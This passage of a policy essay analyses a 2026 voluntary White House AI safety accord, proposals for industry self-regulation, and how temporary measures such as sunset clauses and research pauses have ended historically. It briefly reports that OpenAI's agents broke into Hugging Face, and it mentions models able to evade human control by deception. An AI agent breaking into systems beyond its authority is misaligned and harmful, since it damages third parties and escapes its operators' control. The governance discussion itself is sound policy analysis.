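The administration's first argument is that companies understand their models better than any official could. "They're very complex," Trump told reporters, adding that an outsider would find it very hard to get into them. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused AI. This approach relies on criminal law to deal with weaponisation and leaves companies to handle their own mistakes.

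OpenAI showed some signs of self-restraint at the time. The day before the signing, it cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, according to a BBC report cited in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. No regulator had ordered these costly choices, but they came after months of public incidents, and a company under less scrutiny might have chosen differently.

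The second argument is speed. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was elusive. A voluntary agreement avoids both problems because the signatories can change it at their next meeting. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

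The accord was faster than a statute but saved no time over an earlier executive order. The senators who were negotiating a federal law that month could not agree on a text, while the executives signed the accord at the White House after a single lunch. But a president can also issue binding orders under existing law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, and the first deadline under the accord falls 93 days after the signing. The voluntary route did avoid a dispute about whether the Defense Production Act allowed such a requirement.

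Supporters of the accord differ over how much it has achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Basu thought Sacks treated the matter as settled.

### Turning the companies' meetings into a self-regulator

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects this agreement to lead to a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw FINRA as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

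Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work but sees five pitfalls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* lists them as who sets the standards, whether the public and allies accept them, how to respond to national security incidents, the safety of open-weight models, and competition with China.

Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety standards and then judge their own work. Left alone, the companies would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how well people can control it. They might not check whether a model could reveal classified insights or leak personal information. Nguyen would therefore have the security agencies contribute to the standards through an institution that can already test frontier models, such as Sandia National Laboratories.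 Civil society groups would choose an organisation to represent them on harms such as those to children.

To win public acceptance, the new body would add a second class of members, including government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use frontier models. These members would advise on the standards, and if the companies rejected their advice, they could object publicly or appeal to an official chosen by the Force. Allies would also have a forum, which Britain's AI Security Institute could join. The Force and the companies would agree in advance on notification procedures for serious incidents.

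These are sensible proposals, and the Force could start on most of them before February. The right to appeal is probably the most valuable, because the companies would have to explain a refusal to someone outside the industry. But a developer could leave an AI body whenever a standard became inconvenient and keep selling its models, whereas most brokers can't simply leave FINRA. Nguyen does expect the Force to consider whether the new body needs executive or legislative support.

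### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. Of the six signatories of the 2026 accord, only xAI had not made the earlier promises. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

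The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done. It found welcome progress, such as more testing by people trying to break the models and more work on watermarks, but little that would let outsiders hold the companies to account.

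Jennifer Wang and colleagues assessed the companies more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored what all sixteen companies had made public against the eight promises. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

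Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero on protecting its weights may still have had excellent security. But the public could not distinguish that company from one that had done nothing, and voluntary commitments depend on the public being able to see the difference. High scores do not guarantee safety either, since OpenAI scored highest and its agents broke into Hugging Face a year later.

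The 2023 promises were also hard to break, because a company that promises to "invest in" security keeps its word if it spends anything at all. The 2026 accord improves on this, since hiring an auditor is a definite act and now has a date. An outside audit could also solve the problem that limited Wang and colleagues, because an auditor can inspect security measures that a company would be unwise to publish. That advantage disappears if the auditor's conclusions also stay secret.

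### When a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It has no penalties, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Under the accord, the Force can only object if a company has not hired an auditor by 1 January.

MercoPress reports criticism from two law professors. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney objected that companies could "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne feared that self-regulation would bring only minimal safeguards. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. Duball quotes him as saying that the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

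Other laws could impose some consequences. The FTC might act against a company that advertised an audit it never had, and investors can sue a listed company, such as Google or Nvidia, that misleads them about its safety practices. But these laws punish false statements, so a company that openly said it had changed its mind about the auditor would be fairly safe from both.

Courts can also order compensation for victims of an accident, whatever the company promised. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian law against computer fraud and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, developers will have a stronger reason to control their agents than the accord gives them. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that its models could expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

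The government can also apply informal pressure. In June it used an order under export law to take Anthropic's two best models offline, and every signatory knows it could find a way to do something similar again. This may well make the companies keep their promises. But it is a poor substitute for a published penalty, because companies can't know the consequences of missing a deadline, and officials could punish a critic while excusing a friend. Senator Warner's bill would fine companies by the day, so they would at least know the penalty in advance.

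Competition is a harder test of the accord. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring is too weak for a model due for release in a week, and that repairs would take three months. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the fault, but the accord doesn't require a delay. If a rival has just released a stronger model, the directors will be under heavy pressure to release theirs before the repairs are done. A binding rule would protect the careful company by holding its rivals to the same delay.

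### The end of the 120 days

It is unclear whether the Force will dissolve, carry on or hand its work to another body on 12 February. The companies' promises have no expiry date. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap until Congress legislates, but Trump still opposes such legislation, and Stan reported that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to turn their promises into law over time. By contrast, the companies that signed in 2023 intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

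The timing also limits what the Force can learn before the period ends. The companies' minimum standards are due only twelve days earlier. An auditor hired on 31 December would have had six weeks, very little time to examine how a frontier developer trains, tests and monitors its models. Unless the Force extends its work, it will probably have to advise the president on self-regulation before seeing any audit results.

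## How temporary measures end

The Super Intelligence Force has no clear ending, which is not unusual. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, which set out who can declare an emergency and how, but give much less detail about how one ends.

A temporary measure can end in at least five ways:

1. It expires on a date. Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004.
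2. It expires when a condition comes true. Some American pandemic laws of 2020 applied only "during the national emergency".
3. Permanent law replaces it. In the late 1980s, Congress passed a stopgap law on the medical benefits of retired workers whose employers had filed for bankruptcy, then made the protection permanent in 1988.
4. Legislators or officials keep renewing it, so that it hardly ends at all. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents went on renewing it every year for more than four decades.
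5. A new government revokes it, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110.

One measure can go through several of these stages. Britain introduced emergency anti-terrorism powers in 1974, during the conflict in Northern Ireland. According to the Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, deaths had fallen sharply by 1977, but the powers remained for 26 years in total, until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

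### What a sunset clause is for

Under a sunset clause, a law expires unless legislators renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that this default matters a great deal because passing legislation is so hard. The idea is old. The US Constitution limits military appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would require Congress to reconsider regularly, in public, whether the country needed an army.

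Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognised risks. The reasons fit frontier AI well. Legislators know little at first, and a renewal vote lets them use what they have learnt since. People also tend to overestimate a danger that is recent or vivid, and a temporary law lets a government respond without committing itself for decades. Companies often know more than legislators and have reasons to hide bad news, but a company that needs another vote in three years may suffer at that vote if it has misled people. Venture capitalists fund start-ups in stages for much the same reasons.

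A temporary law doesn't necessarily take more effort than a permanent one. Gersen separates the effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. Suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass and 10 a year to defend against repeal. A three-year version might take only 60 to pass, because opponents have less to fear, and almost nothing to defend, because they can wait for it to expire. If renewal takes another 60, the total is 120, compared with 130 for the permanent law over the same three years. If renewal takes 80, the total is 140, and the permanent law would have taken less effort. Either way, much of the work is left to a future legislature, which may be busier or less sympathetic.

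Supporters also hope that an end date will win over opponents. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested this on 1,639 American adults, who each read about a law on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Some versions had no sunset clause, some expired on a set date, and some expired depending on an evaluation of the results. The clauses didn't raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but didn't make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Legislators may react differently from the public, and the study didn't cover AI, but an end date alone probably won't persuade many opponents of AI regulation.

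The theory also depends on legislators taking the second vote seriously, and their record is mixed. Gersen notes that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain groups of workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and doubts that sunset provisions usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

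British experience supports sceptics of sunset clauses. In 2003, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in a debate on renewing the indefinite detention of foreign terrorist suspects, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. Thirteen MPs attended a similar debate in 2006. In 2016, a committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to extend another set of anti-terrorism powers for five years, and the House of Commons then approved them without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). One committee member complained that nobody had explained how well the powers had worked.

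Evidence from American states suggests that sunset laws work best when legislators might really let an agency or rule lapse and must actively choose to renew it, according to Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Otherwise, the expiry dates become "symbolic deadlines".

### Why emergency powers persist

Gross (2003) explains how temporary powers become normal. Officials get used to working with fewer restraints and start using the powers for other purposes. When the next crisis comes, they ask for more than the powers they already have.

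In Israel, emergency powers have lasted for decades and been put to new uses. The British authorities in Palestine issued harsh emergency regulations in 1945, which Jewish lawyers there condemned as a grave danger to life and freedom. Israel kept the regulations after independence, and nearly all of them were still in force when Gross wrote. From 1974, Israeli governments also used a separate emergency power, originally a security measure, almost routinely in labour disputes.

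*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes making each renewal of emergency powers harder to pass than the last. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and any further extension 80%. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, so the government could not hide from them the facts they needed to vote.

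In the US Senate, 21 of the 100 members could end a measure under this system after about seven months. That would suit an emergency order against one AI company, which should be short anyway, but not a reporting duty, which burdens companies little and becomes more useful as officials collect more reports.

The Cato Institute proposes a simpler rule for emergencies declared by an American president. They would expire within about 20 days unless Congress approved them, and Congress would have to approve each yearly renewal. At present the president can renew an emergency alone. If Congress votes to end one, the president can veto the decision, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. These rules help explain why the Iranian emergency has lasted so long.

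Some scholars think the fear of permanent emergency powers is exaggerated. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) criticises the view that constitutional limits should apply as strictly in an emergency as in normal times, and disputes the "ratchet" theory that powers expand in each crisis and never fully shrink again. Some historical examples count against the ratchet theory. The US government closed its wartime censorship office in 1945 and had dropped most price controls by the end of 1946.

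Whether a temporary measure lasts may depend largely on who wants it to continue. Officials valued the powers that Gross describes, and the people subject to them were often unpopular or poorly organised. Price controls, by contrast, burdened businesses that could fight back. Reporting duties and pauses for frontier AI burden some of the world's richest companies, so these measures may well end too early. An informal power to take a model offline, like the one officials found in export law in June 2026, is closer to what Gross fears, because officials can use it when they like and no legislature has to renew it.

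### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learnt to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing viruses, into a form that could multiply in bacteria. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have followed it.

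About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched the danger. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

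Later studies suggested that the risks of recombinant DNA research were smaller than Berg's group had feared. NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years, though they still exist. Congress considered several bills on the subject in the late 1970s but passed none, so the lasting rules came from NIH, a funding agency.

### Nuclear licences, 1979 to 1980

After the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped granting operating licences to new plants. On 7 December, President Carter endorsed the pause but urged the commission to finish its reforms within six months, as the NRC (1980) explained in a letter to a member of the public.

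The commission resumed licensing before every reform was in place. On 28 February 1980, it approved a licence for the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee to load fuel and run tests at low power. Its staff were still preparing the full plan of reforms in April. The commission granted the first full-power licence in August, to a plant in Virginia, about two months after Carter's deadline.

The pause gave the commission time to learn why the accident had surprised everyone. The NRC's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Three Mile Island* explains that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. The commission set up an office to review such data and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. It also required an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles of every plant.

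The reforms and some of the delay outlasted the pause. In 1981, about eleven nearly finished plants still had no licence, partly because the commission had moved staff from licensing to safety reviews. The commission licensed more than 40 reactors for full power in the nine years after August 1980. But New York State refused to help plan an evacuation around the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed not to operate it. New rules can therefore keep a company from operating even after a pause ends.

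### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study them. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists with existing grants to stop such experiments voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

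The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. Consultants wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, and an advisory board concluded in May 2016 that a small class of experiments needed extra review. The government adopted a review procedure on 19 December 2017 and lifted the pause the same day, after three years and two months.

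The government learnt which experiments worried experts most, but not how likely an accident was, because there was little data on human error in laboratories. The new procedure was also weak. Funding agencies decided which projects to send for review, and they sent only a handful. The first pause had only postponed the dispute, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government wrote a stricter policy.

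### The USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 to 2020

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under its sunset clauses, sixteen of the new surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Gross questioned in 2003 whether these clauses would make much difference.

At first that doubt looked justified. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 powers permanent in March 2006. It gave a new end date to the other two, which covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone. A 2004 law's power to watch foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group had the same end date. Congress extended these three powers four times between 2009 and 2011.

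In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used the business records power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. This had not come out in earlier renewal debates, because the programme was secret and many legislators knew little about it. After the disclosure, the next end date gave critics leverage. The powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the law that restored them the next day also ended the bulk collection of phone records. In March 2020, the three powers lapsed again after the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, although investigators could keep using them in cases that had already begun.

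The sunset clauses forced a vote, but they didn't give legislators the facts they needed. Without Snowden's disclosures, the 2015 vote might have gone like the earlier ones. But defenders of the programme could have blocked reform by doing nothing if there had been no end date.

### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | What the measure did | What people learnt | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
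| Recombinant DNA | Scientists put off two kinds of experiment from July 1974 | The risks were smaller than they had feared | Agreement on precautions in February 1975 | NIH guidelines from June 1976, which it later relaxed |
| Nuclear licences | The NRC stopped licensing new plants after March 1979 | Nobody had shared warnings from other plants | Low-power licences from February 1980, full-power from August | More inspectors, evacuation plans and slower licensing |
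| Gain-of-function research | The government paused new funding from October 2014 | Which experiments were most worrying, but not the odds of an accident | A new review procedure in December 2017 | Few reviews, and another suspension in 2025 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Officials gained 16 temporary powers in October 2001 | Little, until the leak of 2013 | 14 powers became permanent, and the rest lapsed in 2020 | A ban on bulk collection of phone records from 2015 |

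The first three measures ended in an orderly way because an existing body could write the replacement rules and wanted the work to resume. This is a good reason to create an oversight body before a pause begins. But four well-known cases can't show how often temporary measures end well, and each differs from frontier AI in an important way.

The NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA research by withholding grants. Frontier AI developers mostly pay for their own research, so a government would need inspectors and penalties instead. AI developers also have much more money at stake than biologists did in 1974, when the biotechnology industry barely existed.

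A reactor doesn't change while it waits a year for its licence, and a rival country's reactors don't make it obsolete. During a pause in AI development, chips and algorithms improve, and a foreign competitor may grow stronger. The nuclear commission could also list the repairs needed because it knew what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island. AI researchers still disagree about what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe, so a condition such as "when the reforms are complete" is much harder to define.

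The PATRIOT Act differs most from interim AI safeguards because it gave officials powers over people who often didn't know they were under surveillance. AI companies would know which restrictions applied to them and when the next vote was due.

### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order on AI had no end date or condition for ending, and it lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with many other Biden orders. Three days later, he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The revocation therefore didn't automatically cancel everything the order had produced.

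| Duty or body | What happened to it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duty to report training runs and test results | Lapsed | Companies had to report only because of the order |
| White House AI Council | Lapsed | The order had created it |
| AI Safety and Security Board, which advised on infrastructure | Ended | The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees |
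| US AI Safety Institute | Survived, and became CAISI in June 2025 | It was part of NIST, which has its own statute and budget |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Survived as voluntary advice | NIST had published it in July 2024 |
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Survived | The new administration issued its own requirement in April 2025 |
| Shared computing for academic researchers | Survived | The National Science Foundation ran it under existing powers |

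Finished documents and bodies inside established agencies mostly survived, but the binding duty on companies, which mattered most for frontier AI, did not. Gross would predict that an emergency power would last. The duty probably ended because the new administration didn't want it and the companies had no reason to defend it.

The Trump administration had called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", but it changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find large numbers of unknown flaws in widely used software. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). On 2 June, less than 17 months after the revocation, Trump signed the order that set up the voluntary review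 of new models. Senator Warner welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

PPC Land (2026) somewhat overstates the similarity between the two orders when it calls the change "a full circle" and the new process a voluntary version of almost exactly what Trump had abolished. Biden's order made companies report the results of their own tests but didn't make them hand over a model for officials to examine. The 2026 order invites them to hand one over but lets them refuse. It also covers fewer dangers, since its review concentrates on cyber abilities. Biden's definition of a powerful model, in the copy kept by AGORA, included models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception.

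If the reporting duty had stayed in force, officials would probably have learned about Mythos's training and test results before the public announcement. Instead, they had to rely on what Anthropic chose to tell them, then design a new process in 60 days. Defenders of the revocation can reply that voters elected a president who opposed the order, and that a president should be able to end a policy a predecessor began alone. That is a fair point about democracy, and also a reason to put interim measures in a statute. A law passed in October 2023 with a two-year limit would have outlasted Biden's open-ended order by about nine months, unless Congress had repealed it.

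### Choosing the ending in advance

A temporary measure should usually end when a set condition is met or on a fixed date, whichever is earlier, unless the legislature votes to extend it. The condition ties the measure more closely to its purpose, since research may not keep to a timetable, while the date is easy to plan around and ends the measure even if the condition is never met. The heavier the burden, the shorter the measure should be. A reporting duty could run for three years before its first renewal, a pause for six to twelve months, and an emergency order for a few days.

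Someone must decide whether the condition for ending a pause has been met. An agency that gains power from the pause may keep finding reasons to continue it, while a president who dislikes the pause may declare the condition met too soon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be a more neutral judge. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give the head of the GAO power to execute a law, because Congress can remove that official. The GAO could still publish a finding and leave the formal decision to a department, which would have to respond within 30 days and give reasons that a court could review.

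Vacancies can also delay a decision. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. If ending a pause had required a vote of that board, the pause would have lasted more than five years.

Drafters next choose what happens to a measure if the legislature does nothing. A burdensome measure should normally lapse, so that its supporters have to defend it. A light one can reasonably continue until an equivalent duty takes effect. A middle course is to replace a strict measure with a lighter one. Congress did something similar in its 2010 law on mortgages, under which certain duties would take effect in January 2013 if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had not yet written rules for them. The bureau published its main rules that month.

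Ending a temporary measure well also requires a plan for handing over the work. When Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, it moved the regulatory staff and their records to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and kept existing licences and rules in force until the new commission changed them. Companies didn't have to reapply, and plants remained regulated throughout the handover.

An AI regulator would need similar arrangements. Testers who have spent two years learning how models fail should be able to transfer without competing for their own jobs. Unfinished investigations and emergency orders should continue under the new body, with their original time limits. The law should specify in advance which confidential records the new body may use to support a penalty. The reporting system the Super Intelligence Force is building needs such rules before February, since no statute names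 a body to take it over.

### A pause that waits for an unfunded agency

Suppose Congress bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from 1 January 2028. The law creates a licensing agency and ends the ban "when rules are in force". It leaves the agency's budget to the yearly spending bills, and Congress never passes one that funds the agency.

The agency exists in law but can't hire anyone, and federal officials generally may not accept unpaid work. Without staff, it can't draft rules, hold the required public consultation or publish a final version. The pause continues because the condition for ending it is never met.

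Ending the pause now requires either a budget for the agency or a new law. In the Senate, 41 members can usually block either one by refusing to end debate. A minority could therefore turn a temporary pause into a lasting ban that Congress never voted for. The usual positions would also reverse, with AI companies lobbying to fund their own regulator and people who want to stop frontier AI altogether having a reason to oppose that funding.

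The pause would also weaken each year. The Justice Department could still prosecute a company that broke the law, but there would be no inspectors to discover an illegal run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run just below the limit in January 2031 would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028, or 27 times the limit. Law-abiding companies still could not build the largest models, but the pause would no longer prevent them from building models with the abilities that had worried Congress.

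The table shows how other wordings would work if Congress still never funded the agency.

| How long the pause lasts | Position on 1 January 2031 |
|---|---|
| Until rules are in force | The pause continues, and nobody inspects |
| 18 months | The pause ended on 1 July 2029, and nothing replaced it |
| Until rules are in force, but no more than 18 months | The same, because the rules never came |
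| No more than 18 months, after which default rules in the statute apply | The pause ended on 1 July 2029, and companies must follow the default rules |

The last version is the safest, as long as the default rules can work without the new agency. For example, they could require companies to report large training runs to the Commerce Department, have an outside group test each model before release, and keep a working way to shut it down. The Attorney General could enforce them in court. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill also depends on a new agency, but the bill's summary mentions no such fallback.

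Congress could also fund the agency outside the yearly spending bills to protect its budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to take its next instalment, so guaranteed funding doesn't help if the director doesn't want the agency to work. Default rules would still apply, because they wouldn't depend on the director.
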